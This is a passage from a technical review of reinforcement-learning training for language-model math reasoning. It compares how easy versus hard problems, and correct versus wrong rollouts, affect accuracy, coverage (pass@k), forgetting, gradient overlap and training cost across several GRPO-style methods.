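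A repeat with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave similar results. On OlympiadBench, pass@128 fell from 61.0% to 57.8% after training on hard problems and to 50.4% after training on the full dataset. On MATH-500, it fell from 91.3% to 89.1% and 83.4%, respectively. On Minerva, it barely changed in either case. Training on hard problems therefore did less damage than training on the full dataset, but it still lowered pass@128 on two of the three benchmarks. These figures don't measure ordinary accuracy, which practice on easy problems would be most likely to improve.

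When Nguyen and colleagues extended the hard-only run from 512 to 2,048 steps, pass@128 kept rising on problems that the starting model had never solved, but overall coverage fell because the model gradually lost the ability to solve some easy problems. On a benchmark where the starting model can already solve 95% of the problems, losing 2% of those lowers coverage by 1.9 points, while solving a fifth of the remainder raises it by only 1. On an unfamiliar benchmark where most problems are unsolved, the same rates of loss and gain would produce a large net gain.

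The forgetting supports the signal-loss hypothesis, since the model got worse at the kind of problem its training left out. But a long run can also make a model lose old skills, whatever problems it trains on. A 2,048-step run with a few easy problems mixed in would distinguish between the two explanations, but the study didn't include one.

### Why do hard problems improve so slowly?

Nguyen and colleagues trace the slow progress to the model's internal representations, the features that it computes from a text and uses to choose the next token. They argue that reinforcement learning leaves these features almost unchanged. In this "lazy" regime, a straight-line approximation around the starting parameters $\theta_0$ describes the trained model well:

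$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)^\top(\theta - \theta_0).$$

Training can then only recombine the starting features, so the model learns problems that fit those features much faster than problems that need new ones.

The first test of the idea used a small image classifier, because its pretraining data could be controlled. The classifier was pretrained on handwritten digits, some much more common than others, and then trained with GRPO. The more uneven the pretraining, the longer the classifier took to learn the rare digits and the fewer parameters changed. Training on rare digits improved coverage at first, but the classifier steadily got worse at the common ones. A randomly initialized network did not lose coverage.

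They compared published language models with their straight-line approximations. The KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of predicted probabilities differ, was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained to imitate example solutions. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its starting point, although the models also differ in training data. Training left 46% to 80% of parameters unchanged in the reinforcement-learning models, and 3% and 70% in the other two, so this measure separates the two methods less clearly.

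Staying close to the start does not prove that unsuitable features cause the slow progress. Arithmetic alone predicts some of it. Suppose that each problem has one parameter z of its own, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and that GRPO with large groups changes z at the rate $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The time to climb from $p_0$ to 0.5 is then

$$T = \frac{2(1-2p_0)}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}},$$

which is 3 units for a problem that starts at 0.2, 8 for one at 0.05 and 20 for one at 0.01. Problems that the model already solves sometimes would pull ahead even if all problems suited its features equally well.

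An experiment by Chen, He and Zhao (2026) in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* helps distinguish these explanations. They studied hard problems, those with a starting pass rate below 10%, and called one "unlearnable" if the model sometimes solved it during training but still had a pass rate below 10% at the end. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30% of the hard problems were unlearnable in all three runs, and 26% were learnable in all three.

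To remove the difference in weight, Chen and colleagues gave every problem exactly one correct and seven wrong rollouts per update, reusing earlier correct rollouts where necessary. The learnable problems improved more slowly than before, so the number of correct rollouts does affect speed. The unlearnable problems still did not improve. They also did not improve when the researchers trained on them alone with 64 rollouts per problem, or when the model imitated correct solutions from a larger model. A shortage of correct rollouts therefore can't explain why the most resistant problems don't improve, and an explanation based on representations is more plausible for them.

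Choosing training data by reward variance can also favor unlearnable problems, because they can keep producing mixed groups while the model gets no better at them. Replacing easy problems with unlearnable ones would not improve training.

### Do similar gradients mean redundancy or transfer?

Chen and colleagues looked for the cause of this resistance in the gradients. They sampled 1,000 rollouts for each of 100 easy, 100 learnable and 100 unlearnable problems, then averaged the gradients of the correct rollouts for each problem. They measured the cosine similarity between each pair of these averages, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

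For the Qwen model, the easy problems had very similar gradients, with cosine similarities above 0.7. The gradients of the unlearnable problems differed from those of the other groups and from one another. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the easy problems' gradients were less similar, with cosines mostly below 0.6, but those of the unlearnable problems were again more likely to be outliers.

Similar gradients offer another reason for the large gradients that Nguyen and colleagues measured on easy subsets. If n problems have gradients of equal length g and an average cosine of c, their mean has length

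$$g\sqrt{c + (1-c)/n}.$$

If each problem's gradient has norm g and each pair of gradients has cosine similarity c, the average gradient over a batch of 256 problems has norm 0.84g when c = 0.7 and 0.32g when c = 0.1. A batch of easy problems could therefore produce a much larger update because its gradients point in similar directions, even if no single problem has a larger gradient.

Whether this makes easy problems redundant depends on what else is in the batch. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give the relevant formula. If the model takes a small step with learning rate η on a rollout y for problem x, the log-probability of a solution y′ to another problem x′ changes by about

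$$\eta\, A(x,y)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x').$$

If two problems have gradients of equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.7, a small step on the first improves the second by 70% as much as an equal step on the second would. Training on one problem therefore helps with the other, which is transfer, but the overlap is also redundancy, since a trainer could drop the second problem and keep most of the benefit.

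Both readings fit the data, but they lead to different advice. If hard but learnable problems share a gradient direction with the easy ones, keeping a few easy problems may help, while hundreds more would add little. Dropping half of the easy problems could therefore have a very different effect from dropping all of them. *BPPO* (2026) reports that correct solutions to the same problem have much more similar gradients than solutions to different problems.

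Chen and colleagues' measurements apply only loosely to saturated problems. They counted any problem with a starting pass rate of at least 10% as easy, so their easy group includes many that other studies would call medium or hard. They also left out wrong rollouts, which carry half the weight in a GRPO update. The similarity they found between gradients may partly reflect habits that every correct solution shares, such as stating the final answer in the required format. When they measured again after 50 training steps, the gradients had spread out, as one would expect if the model had learned such habits by then. The redundancy among easy problems may therefore be greatest at the start of training, before many of them are saturated.

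### When learning one problem harms another

The formula for one problem's effect on another can also give a negative result, meaning that learning to solve some problems lowers the probability of correct solutions to others. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* calls this negative interference. To measure it, the researchers collected four solutions per training problem from the starting model and tracked the probability of the correct ones while they trained the model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. That probability fell during training. Average accuracy rose, but pass@256 dropped below the starting model's after about 300 steps.

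The probability of a correct solution can fall without the model losing the ability to solve the problem, because a model that comes to prefer one correct solution must make others less likely. But across pairs of checkpoints, the fall in probability correlated strongly with the fall in pass@128, which suggests that the models did lose some ability.

Qwen2.5-Math models show how the harm can arise. They solve problems either by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems at first, and the models gradually stopped writing code during training. On Minerva, where code had worked better, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@256 fell from 70.7% to 65.1%, even though its pass@1 rose from 16.8% to 24.0%. The researchers call this "winner-take-all" learning, in which problems the model already solves often determine how it approaches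 the rest.

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found little sign that updates from correct and wrong rollouts cancel each other out. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues studied why models never improve on some hard problems, while *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* examines why a model loses solutions it already had.

As a remedy, *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* proposes SELF, which trains only on problems that the model gets wrong when it always picks the most probable next token. This excludes most problems with a high pass rate. SELF also adds a penalty, called forward KL, for giving low probability to solutions that the starting model would have written. The table shows unweighted averages over four benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and Minerva), with pass@k measured at large k:

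| Model | Measure | Starting model | GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | pass@1 | 22.5 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| | pass@k | 77.5 | 73.0 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | pass@1 | 23.8 | 38.0 | 37.7 |
| | pass@k | 78.1 | 74.2 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | pass@1 | 9.7 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| | pass@k | 60.6 | 53.4 | 63.0 |

SELF kept nearly all of GRPO's gain in ordinary accuracy and raised coverage by 6 to 10 points over GRPO. If frequently solved problems had been essential for accuracy, leaving them out should have lowered it by more than the one point the smallest model lost. But the forward-KL penalty protects the starting model's solutions to easy problems, so it may have prevented the model from forgetting them. It may also account for some of the gain in coverage. SELF changes both the problem selection and the penalty, so comparing it with GRPO cannot show how much each contributed.

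## Are the many correct solutions to one problem redundant?

A trainer can keep an easy problem rather than drop it, but train the model less on its correct solutions. When a model solves a problem seven times out of eight, GRPO already gives the one wrong rollout as much weight as the seven correct ones combined. If those seven largely repeat one another, training should work about as well with fewer of them, or even with none.

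### Training on only the correct or only the wrong rollouts

Zhu and colleagues tested the extreme case by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only the correct rollouts or only the wrong ones, using the 7,500 MATH training problems and eight rollouts per problem. With a reward of +1 for a correct rollout and −1 for a wrong one, the training objective is the sum of two parts. Positive sample reinforcement raises the probability of correct rollouts, and negative sample reinforcement lowers the probability of wrong ones. They also tried a mixture called W-REINFORCE, which keeps both parts but multiplies the reward for correct rollouts by 0.1. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 in %.

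| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct rollouts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong rollouts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| W-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, the model trained without reinforcing any correct solutions came within 0.6 points of GRPO on pass@1 and kept all of the starting model's coverage. Training on correct rollouts alone gave most of the same gain in pass@1 but lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points. The AIME results show the same pattern but are weaker evidence, because the test has 30 problems and each one changes pass@256 by 3.3 points.

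The gap was wider for Qwen3-4B, which can reason at length before answering or skip that step. Zhu and colleagues trained it with long reasoning switched off. Its MATH pass@1 rose to 94.0% with wrong-only training and 93.9% with GRPO, close to the 94.5% the model reached before this training with long reasoning switched on. Correct-only training did not improve the model.

The comparison with GRPO isn't fully controlled. The GRPO runs included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the one-sided runs left it out because they worked better without it.

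### Why wrong rollouts can be enough

Suppose a model answers a problem with solution A 60% of the time, B 30% of the time, and C 10% of the time. A and B are correct, and C is wrong. Training acts on the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Reinforcing a sampled A raises its logit by 0.4 and lowers those of B and C by 0.3 and 0.1 (all changes here are multiplied by the learning rate). B's logit therefore falls three times as much as C's, even though B is correct. Penalizing a sampled C lowers its logit by 0.9 and raises those of A and B by 0.6 and 0.3.

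Averaged over everything the model might sample, however, the two methods make the same update of +0.06 for A, +0.03 for B and −0.09 for C. Their average updates always match because the average score over all rollouts is zero. Decugis and colleagues therefore group W-REINFORCE with plain REINFORCE and Dr. GRPO as methods with the same objective but different baselines.

The difference is in the noise. Under correct-only training, each sampled A lowers the probability of B and each sampled B lowers the probability of A, so a correct solution that happens to go unsampled for a while becomes less likely to be sampled later. This would explain the loss of coverage, and Zhu and colleagues did find that the model's entropy (how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens) fell quickly under correct-only training and stayed near its starting level under wrong-only training. Wrong-only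 training also stops updating the model on a problem once the model always solves it.

The noise argument from the comparison of REINFORCE and Dr. GRPO gives a rough measure of what each side contributes. As before, let N be the average squared size of the irrelevant part of a rollout's score, and let Δ be the contrast $\mu_+ - \mu_-$ between correct and wrong rollouts. Dividing the squared expected update by its noise, per rollout, gives

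$$\text{correct only: } p(1-p)^2\,\frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{N}, \qquad \text{wrong only: } p^2(1-p)\,\frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{N}, \qquad \text{both (Dr. GRPO): } p(1-p)\,\frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{N}.$$

Wrong-only training therefore keeps a share p of the full signal-to-noise ratio, and correct-only training keeps 1−p. At a pass rate of 0.9, the wrong rollouts alone keep 90% of it, although they make up only a tenth of the sample. At a pass rate of 0.05, they keep 5%. The exact shares are unreliable because the calculation assumes equally noisy scores for correct and wrong rollouts, but it is clear that the correct rollouts are nearly dispensable on easy problems and the wrong ones on hard problems.

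W-REINFORCE gives correct rollouts +0.1 and wrong ones −1, which is the same as using a fixed baseline of 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Dr. GRPO's baseline is almost the same for a problem with a pass rate of 0.9, where it also gives correct rollouts an advantage of 0.1. The two methods differ on medium and hard problems, where W-REINFORCE gives correct rollouts much less weight. Its success is therefore not evidence that standard group-relative algorithms overweight correct solutions to easy problems, because their weights on those problems are already about the same as W-REINFORCE's.

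### When wrong rollouts are not enough

Zhu and colleagues report that training only on wrong rollouts gets noticeably worse after hundreds of steps, while W-REINFORCE, which gives correct rollouts a tenth of their usual weight, does not. Even that small weight was apparently enough to keep training stable.

Decugis and colleagues offer an explanation. Penalizing a sampled token shifts probability to other tokens, but the penalty doesn't indicate which ones should gain. With the plain gradient, very unlikely tokens gain almost nothing. But Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales the step for each parameter. When the penalties in a batch outweigh the rewards, it therefore raises even tokens that the model never writes by a similar amount. Over many steps, this fills the model's predictions with unlikely tokens.

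Decugis and colleagues tested the balance on Qwen 2.5 7B by multiplying the advantages of wrong rollouts by a constant and leaving those of correct rollouts unchanged. Too little weight on wrong rollouts made entropy collapse. Too much reduced the updates to a single direction that was the same for every problem, so they no longer carried information about what separates right from wrong. The model's internal representations of correct rollouts were also more alike than those of wrong ones, which fits the idea that correct solutions repeat one another. They advise starting with equal total weight on correct and wrong rollouts, and favouring wrong ones only if entropy collapses. They used a stronger bias for the smaller of two models, multiplying the penalties by 2 or 3.3 in runs with 7 billion parameters and by 1.25 in the run with 32 billion.

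The finding also depends on how well the model can already do the task. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), Wu, Wang and colleagues repeated the split with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training for 300 steps on either mathematics or SynLogic, a set of synthetic logic puzzles. The full method was *DAPO*, and the one-sided runs ignored either the correct or the wrong rollouts. Accuracy is in %.

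| Model and test | Before training | Both kinds | Correct only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 68.7 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 24.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 |

On the logic puzzles, wrong-only training improved neither model, while correct-only training brought large gains but reached only about 60% of the full method's accuracy. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to "model-task alignment", or how well the model's existing abilities fit the task, as measured by pass@k. Penalizing a model's mistakes moves probability to its other answers, which helps only if the model already gives correct solutions a reasonable probability.

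Their data do not fit the two categories perfectly. They class Llama on mathematics as a weak match, yet wrong-only training gave it 4.4 of the full method's 6.1 points on MATH-500. The pass rate explains this result better. Llama solved a third of those problems before training, and by the calculation above, wrong rollouts carry a useful share of the signal at that pass rate but almost none at 1.5%. Correct-only training would therefore do well on the puzzles at first and fall behind as the model improved, which is at least consistent with its final result.

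The limits that Wu and colleagues found matter less for easy problems than they might seem to, because a model that solves a problem 90% of the time is by definition well matched to it. The practical difficulty is that wrong rollouts are rare, so Kim and colleagues try to provoke them with failure-prefix conditioning.

### Discarding the surplus

All of these experiments change the treatment of correct rollouts on every problem. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) changes it only on problems the model solves at least half the time, in a side experiment to its main method, AERO.

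AERO has a budget of 16 rollouts per problem on average. It first generates eight for every problem and then treats the problem according to the result:

- If none is correct, it generates two more at a time until one succeeds or the budget runs out.
- If some are correct but fewer than half, it keeps all the correct rollouts and an equal number of wrong ones.
- If at least half are correct, but not all, it trains on all eight.
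- If all eight are correct, it keeps four. It also replaces the group's mean reward of 1 with an estimate of 0.9, so that the correct rollouts still get a small positive advantage. Problems that remain unsolved after the extra attempts get a similar treatment.

The side experiment extended the balancing to problems with at least half the rollouts correct. From a group with five correct rollouts and three wrong ones, it discarded two correct ones. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the time per step fell from 19.1 to 19.0 minutes. Avg@8, the average accuracy over eight attempts, fell from 0.3452 to 0.3321, and pass@8 fell from 0.6121 to 0.6100. Zhang and colleagues conclude that discarding correct rollouts lowers accuracy and saves almost no time, so AERO keeps them.

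This is the most direct test of redundancy within an easy problem, and it favours the signal-loss hypothesis, but it is not strong evidence. Zhang and colleagues give no significance test for the 1.3-point drop. For the same model, they report p-values of 0.28 for a 0.5-point gap and 0.004 for a 2.4-point gap, so this drop falls between the two.

The size of the intervention is a bigger problem. Total compute per step fell from 1,811 to 1,805 petaFLOPs, which corresponds to about one discarded rollout for every 30 problems if solutions were equally long in both runs. Discarding so little data should hardly lower accuracy by 1.3 points. Either solutions were longer in the second run, which would mean more rollouts were discarded than this estimate, or much of the drop is ordinary variation between training runs.

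The result is also hard to reconcile with the argument for balancing. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the squared size of a group's gradient. For a fixed contrast between correct and wrong rollouts, the bound is largest when the group contains equal numbers of each. The bound is symmetric, so it supports discarding surplus correct rollouts as much as surplus wrong ones. Discarding surplus wrong rollouts on harder problems did no visible harm (Avg@8 was 0.345 with it and 0.340 without). But discarding surplus correct rollouts apparently did, so a larger gradient is evidently not always better.

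Discarding correct rollouts as redundant changes the weights of those that remain. Suppose a group has seven correct rollouts and one wrong one, and the trainer discards six of the correct ones. If it then recomputes the mean and standard deviation, the advantages go from +0.38 and −2.65 to +1 and −1. The group's multiplier σ rises from 0.33 to 0.5, so this easy problem gets 1.5 times its previous weight in the expected update. The update also relies on one correct rollout instead of seven, and the variance of its noise quadruples.

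If the trainer keeps the original advantages instead, the remaining two rollouts have weights of +0.38 and −2.65. These no longer sum to zero, so the update mostly penalizes the wrong rollout and carries the same risks as training only on wrong rollouts. Recomputing the advantages changes much less for a group of five correct and three wrong rollouts, where the multiplier rises by 3% and the noise variance by a third.

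The surplus correct rollouts help even if they contain no new way of solving the problem. They give the algorithm a better estimate of a typical correct solution to compare with the mistake.

### Why discarding rollouts can save little

Discarding a rollout after the model has written it saves only the compute needed to process it in the update. AERO saves compute mainly this way, since all the methods that Zhang and colleagues compared used the same generation compute. AERO trained on about 4.6 rollouts per problem, while GRPO trained on all 16, which cut update time by 61% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 68% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Whole steps were 1.8 and 1.9 times as fast, respectively. Average accuracy was slightly higher than GRPO's for both models, but the difference was not significant for the smaller model and was borderline for the larger one (p = 0.05).

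Those savings are large because updates took up most of each step. If generation took equally long under both methods, the reported timings imply that the update made up nearly three quarters of a GRPO step. These runs capped solutions at 1,536 tokens. In training on long solutions, generation often takes half the time or more. With an even split, the same 61% cut in update time would shorten a step by only about 30%.

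The side experiment saved almost nothing for a different reason. AERO had already removed most of what could be removed. It never trained on more than eight rollouts for an easy problem, and it had halved the groups in which all eight were correct, so only mixed groups were left to trim.

AERO does shift generation from easy problems to hard ones, without reducing the total. Easy problems get eight rollouts instead of 16, and the rest of the budget goes to problems with no correct rollout. For the smaller model, this lowered the share of problems with no correct rollout from 34% under GRPO to 26%.

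*Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) also proposes generating many rollouts and training on few. Its method, PODS, keeps the m of n rollouts whose rewards have the greatest variance. The paper proves that this subset always consists of the k highest-reward rollouts and the m − k lowest, for some k, so the trainer can find it quickly by sorting. When rewards are 0 or 1, the subset is split as evenly as possible between correct and wrong rollouts. From 14 correct rollouts and two wrong ones, a subset of four would contain two of each, and a subset of eight would contain both wrong rollouts and six correct ones. On easy problems, this is almost exactly the selection that Zhang and colleagues found unhelpful. But PODS can still help overall, because shorter updates leave time for more of them.

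### Are the correct solutions duplicates?

Discarding correct rollouts at random treats them as interchangeable. A more careful method would compare their text or their gradients to identify which ones repeat the others.

*DRA-GRPO* (2025) notes that two correct solutions can reason in very different ways and still earn nearly the same reward. It therefore compares the meaning of the rollouts and divides each one's reward by one plus a measure of how much its content overlaps with the rest of the group, so a common solution earns less than an unusual one. With rewards of 0 and 1, this changes only the rewards of correct rollouts, because a wrong one gets 0 however original it is.

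As a side effect, the adjusted rewards differ even when all eight rollouts on an easy problem are correct, so the group no longer has zero variance. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies even small differences, and the update lowers the probability of the more typical solutions although they are correct. This could preserve variety or make the model worse at a problem it had mastered.

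Different texts do not guarantee different gradients, however. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SALT*, measured the overlap in the gradients themselves. Let $u_i$ be the gradient contribution of rollout i, meaning its advantage times its score. Their effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left\|\sum_i u_i\right\|^2}{\sum_i \|u_i\|^2}.$$

If the contributions from m rollouts are equally large and at right angles to one another, this is 1. If they cancel, it is 0. If they are all identical, it is m, which makes the name misleading: eight copies of one contribution count as eight, although seven of them add nothing new. The quantity measures how well the rollouts pull together. To measure how many different directions they cover, Chang and colleagues use the participation ratio, which they compute from the eigenvalues λ of the matrix of inner products between the rollouts'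 gradients:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

This is 1 for identical gradients and m for m equally long gradients at right angles.

As the group size increased from 2 to 256 with GRPO and *DAPO*, the participation ratio rose much more slowly than the number of rollouts, and the effective sample size fell. Additional rollouts mostly covered directions already in the group, and they increasingly cancelled one another. This agrees with *BPPO*'s finding that correct solutions to the same problem have similar gradients, and it is the best evidence that rollouts within a group overlap heavily.

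The overlap is not necessarily waste. A component that correct and wrong solutions share carries no information about how to solve the problem, and the baseline is meant to cancel it. Chang and colleagues pool correct and wrong rollouts and do not separate problems by pass rate, so their measurements cannot show whether correct solutions to easy problems overlap more than other rollouts do.

Their method, SALT, finds the few directions that dominate the gradients in a batch and keeps the part of the advantages that lies along them. It adds back only the positive advantages from the remainder, and adds back more of them when cancellation is strong. Correct rollouts with unusual gradients therefore still have some influence on the update. Computing full gradients for every rollout would take too much computation, so SALT uses the gradients of the model's last layer instead.

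SALT raised scores by an average of 2.4 points across five benchmarks and two model sizes, and increased training time by about 7.7%. The gains were largest on tasks with the most cancellation, with 3.7 points on one set of logic puzzles compared with 1.3 on a simple programming benchmark. This supports the diagnosis, but SALT also changes the total weight of correct and wrong rollouts, which alone can affect results.

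Among these methods, the ones that actually remove rollouts from training save time only on the update, and the ones that re-weight them save none:

| Method | Treatment of surplus correct rollouts | Generation cost | Update cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-only training | Ignores all correct rollouts | Unchanged | Lower |
| W-REINFORCE | Gives them a tenth of the weight | Unchanged | Unchanged |
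| AERO | Keeps them in mixed groups, keeps four if all eight are correct | Unchanged in total, moved to harder problems | 61–68% less time |
| PODS | Drops them to balance the group | Unchanged | Lower |
| DRA-GRPO | Lowers the reward of similar solutions | Unchanged | Unchanged, but adds a text comparison |
| SALT | Favours those with unusual gradients | Unchanged | Unchanged, but adds a gradient comparison |

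To save generation as well, the model has to write fewer solutions. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the group from 16 rollouts to eight, using plain GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Avg@8 fell from 0.340 to 0.321. With two rollouts it fell to 0.282, so the extra rollouts helped on average. But this cut applied to every problem, including hard ones, which need large groups to produce even one correct solution. AERO cut rollouts for easy problems, gave them to hard ones, and lost no accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did not test fewer rollouts for easy problems with nothing else changed, which would settle the matter.

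## What does training on easy, medium or hard problems alone show?

Several teams have tested directly how useful easy problems are by training one copy of a model on easy problems and another on hard ones, and they reached conflicting conclusions. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, found that models gained most from the hardest tenth of a dataset and least from the easiest tenth. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), medium problems helped most, easy ones gave smaller but steady gains, and hard ones helped least. Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, found that small models did about as well or better when training left out the hardest problems.

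Much of the conflict comes from the words "easy" and "hard", which refer to different problems in each study.

### What counts as hard?

Pikus and colleagues measured difficulty by the starting model's pass rate. The model made five attempts at each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and ten at each of 125 puzzles about objects that people repeatedly swap. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* also uses pass rates, from eight attempts at each MATH problem. Yadav and colleagues instead used the levels from 1 to 5 that come with MATH, which describe difficulty for people.

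Difficulty levels assigned by people are a poor guide to how hard a problem is for a particular model. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten models on sets graded this way and found that training fails if the difficulty does not suit the model. Before training, the weakest of these models solved 4% of MATH-500 and the strongest 69%. The smallest model that Yadav and colleagues trained, with 0.5 billion parameters, solved only 33% of level 3 algebra problems and 21% of level 3 number theory problems, even after training on levels 1 to 3. If graded by the model's pass rate, many of these "low-difficulty" problems would count as medium or hard.

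*Learning from Less* (Bauer, Walshe and colleagues, 2026) defines difficulty in a third way, by the share of ten language models that solve a problem. This is less arbitrary than a human label, but it still does not measure difficulty for the model being trained.

A few attempts give only a rough estimate of a problem's pass rate. A model with a true pass rate of 0.8 on a problem has a 17% chance of solving it in all of eight rollouts, and a model with a true pass rate of 0.1 has a 59% chance of failing all of five. Sets of "always solved" and "never solved" problems therefore include some that the model sometimes solves. It also matters when pass rates are measured, and Nguyen and colleagues ranked problems by pass rate after a full training run rather than before it.

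Yu, Jang and Yu (2026) avoided several of these issues in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*. They sampled 12 solutions per problem, dropped problems whose solutions were all correct or all wrong, and trained on sets of equal size.

| Study | Models | Measure of difficulty | Does "hard" include never-solved problems? | Training problems | Results measured by |
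|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pikus and colleagues | Qwen3, Phi-4 and Llama, 4 to 14 billion parameters | Pass rate in 5 or 10 attempts | Yes | 747 (GSM8K) or 12 (puzzles) per set | Accuracy on the same kind of problem |
| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-Math, 1.5 to 7 billion | Pass rate in 8 attempts | The hardest set has only problems unsolved in 8 attempts | Subsets of 7,500 | Pass@1 on five benchmarks |
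| Yadav and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 3 billion | Human level | Yes, but no run used hard problems alone | All levels, or the 45% in levels 1 to 3 | Accuracy on MATH |
| Yu, Jang and Yu | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Pass rate in 12 attempts | No | 1,400 per set | Average accuracy and pass@256 |
| Bauer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Share of ten models that succeed | Yes, but no run used hard problems alone | 100 to 500 | Accuracy on the same kind of problem |
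| Zeng and colleagues | Ten base models, 0.5 to 32 billion | Human level | Yes | About 8,000 per set | Accuracy on several benchmarks |

### Why did the easiest tenth teach so little?

Pikus and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps, with one problem and eight rollouts per step. Their abstract reports gains of up to 47% for hard problems and 3% to 15% for easy ones. However, the largest gain in their results is 40.3 points, and the range for easy problems holds for only three of the four models on GSM8K. The table shows the gain on GSM8K in percentage points, with the number of steps that had a mixed group in brackets.

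| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 (37) | 26.7 (245) | 29.5 (190) | 34.2 (341) |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 (78) | 24.3 (189) | 34.9 (184) | 39.4 (295) |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 (66) | 28.5 (233) | 36.2 (215) | 37.3 (402) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.5 (209) | 39.4 (420) | 39.4 (393) | 40.3 (552) |

Training on easy problems wasted most of the rollouts, as the signal-efficiency hypothesis predicts. For Qwen3-4B, only 3.7% of groups from the easiest tenth were mixed, as expected at a pass rate of about 0.995. Across models and sets, the share of mixed groups accounted for about two thirds of the variation in gains (R² = 0.66).

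However, the few mixed groups from easy problems were not clearly less useful than those from hard ones. Qwen3-4B gained about 0.09 points per mixed group on easy problems and 0.10 on hard ones. Phi-4 and Llama gained more than twice as much per mixed group on easy problems as on hard ones. This comparison favors the easy sets, because the first updates in a run tend to bring the largest gains. Still, it suggests that easy problems were less useful mainly because they rarely produced a signal, not because the signal was poor.

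The set-up worsened the effect of that shortage. Each step used only one problem, so if the model got every answer in the group right, it had no other problem to learn from in that step. The runs also penalised moving away from the starting model, with a coefficient of 0.1 (*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* uses 0.001). On a step without a mixed group, only this penalty acts, and it pulls the model back towards where it started. This was the case for 963 of Qwen3-4B's 1,000 steps on easy problems. Training on the easy set might have worked better with a larger batch and a smaller penalty.

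On GSM8K, the hardest tenth beat a random tenth by only 1 to 5 points, compared with 22 to 31 points over the easiest tenth on the three stronger models. A random tenth also beat the middle tenth on those three models, although it usually produced fewer mixed groups, so a range of difficulties may be useful in itself. Ye, in a blog post about the study, nevertheless advises against random selection because it uses part of the budget on easy problems.

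The puzzle results are less reliable because each training set had only 12 puzzles, about a tenth of the 125. Training on the hardest 12 gave the largest gains for all three models tested (13.6, 22.4 and 32.8 points), but Phi-4 also gained 29.6 points from the easiest 12.

Pikus and colleagues also report that only the model trained on hard problems improved on AIME 2025, where its pass@8 rose from 33.3% before training to 40.0% after. They used the first of that year's two exams, which has 15 questions, so the model solved six questions instead of five.

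### Were the hard problems really hard?

In a second experiment, Pikus and colleagues split 1,000 GSM8K problems into those the starting model solved less than 25% of the time and the rest. Phi-4 reached 92% accuracy after training on the harder group, 80% after training on the rest, and 85% after training on all of them. Qwen3-4B reached 84%, 70% and 77%, respectively.

Phi-4's success rate was surprisingly low for a model with 14 billion parameters. It fell below 25% on 343 of the 1,000 problems, whereas Qwen2.5-7B, an older model half its size, solved 88% of the GSM8K test before reinforcement learning when Zeng and colleagues evaluated it. Phi-4 probably could solve many of those 343 problems but gave its answers in a form that the checking program could not read, or ran out of space. If so, part of the gain from training on "hard" problems came from learning to present an answer, and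 the model learned little from the problems it always solved because it already presented those answers correctly.

Even if all the failures were mathematical, Qwen3-4B evidently solved many of these problems some of the time, since a third of the groups from its hardest tenth were mixed over the course of training. The result therefore supports training on problems that a model can learn to solve, but provides little evidence about problems it never solves.

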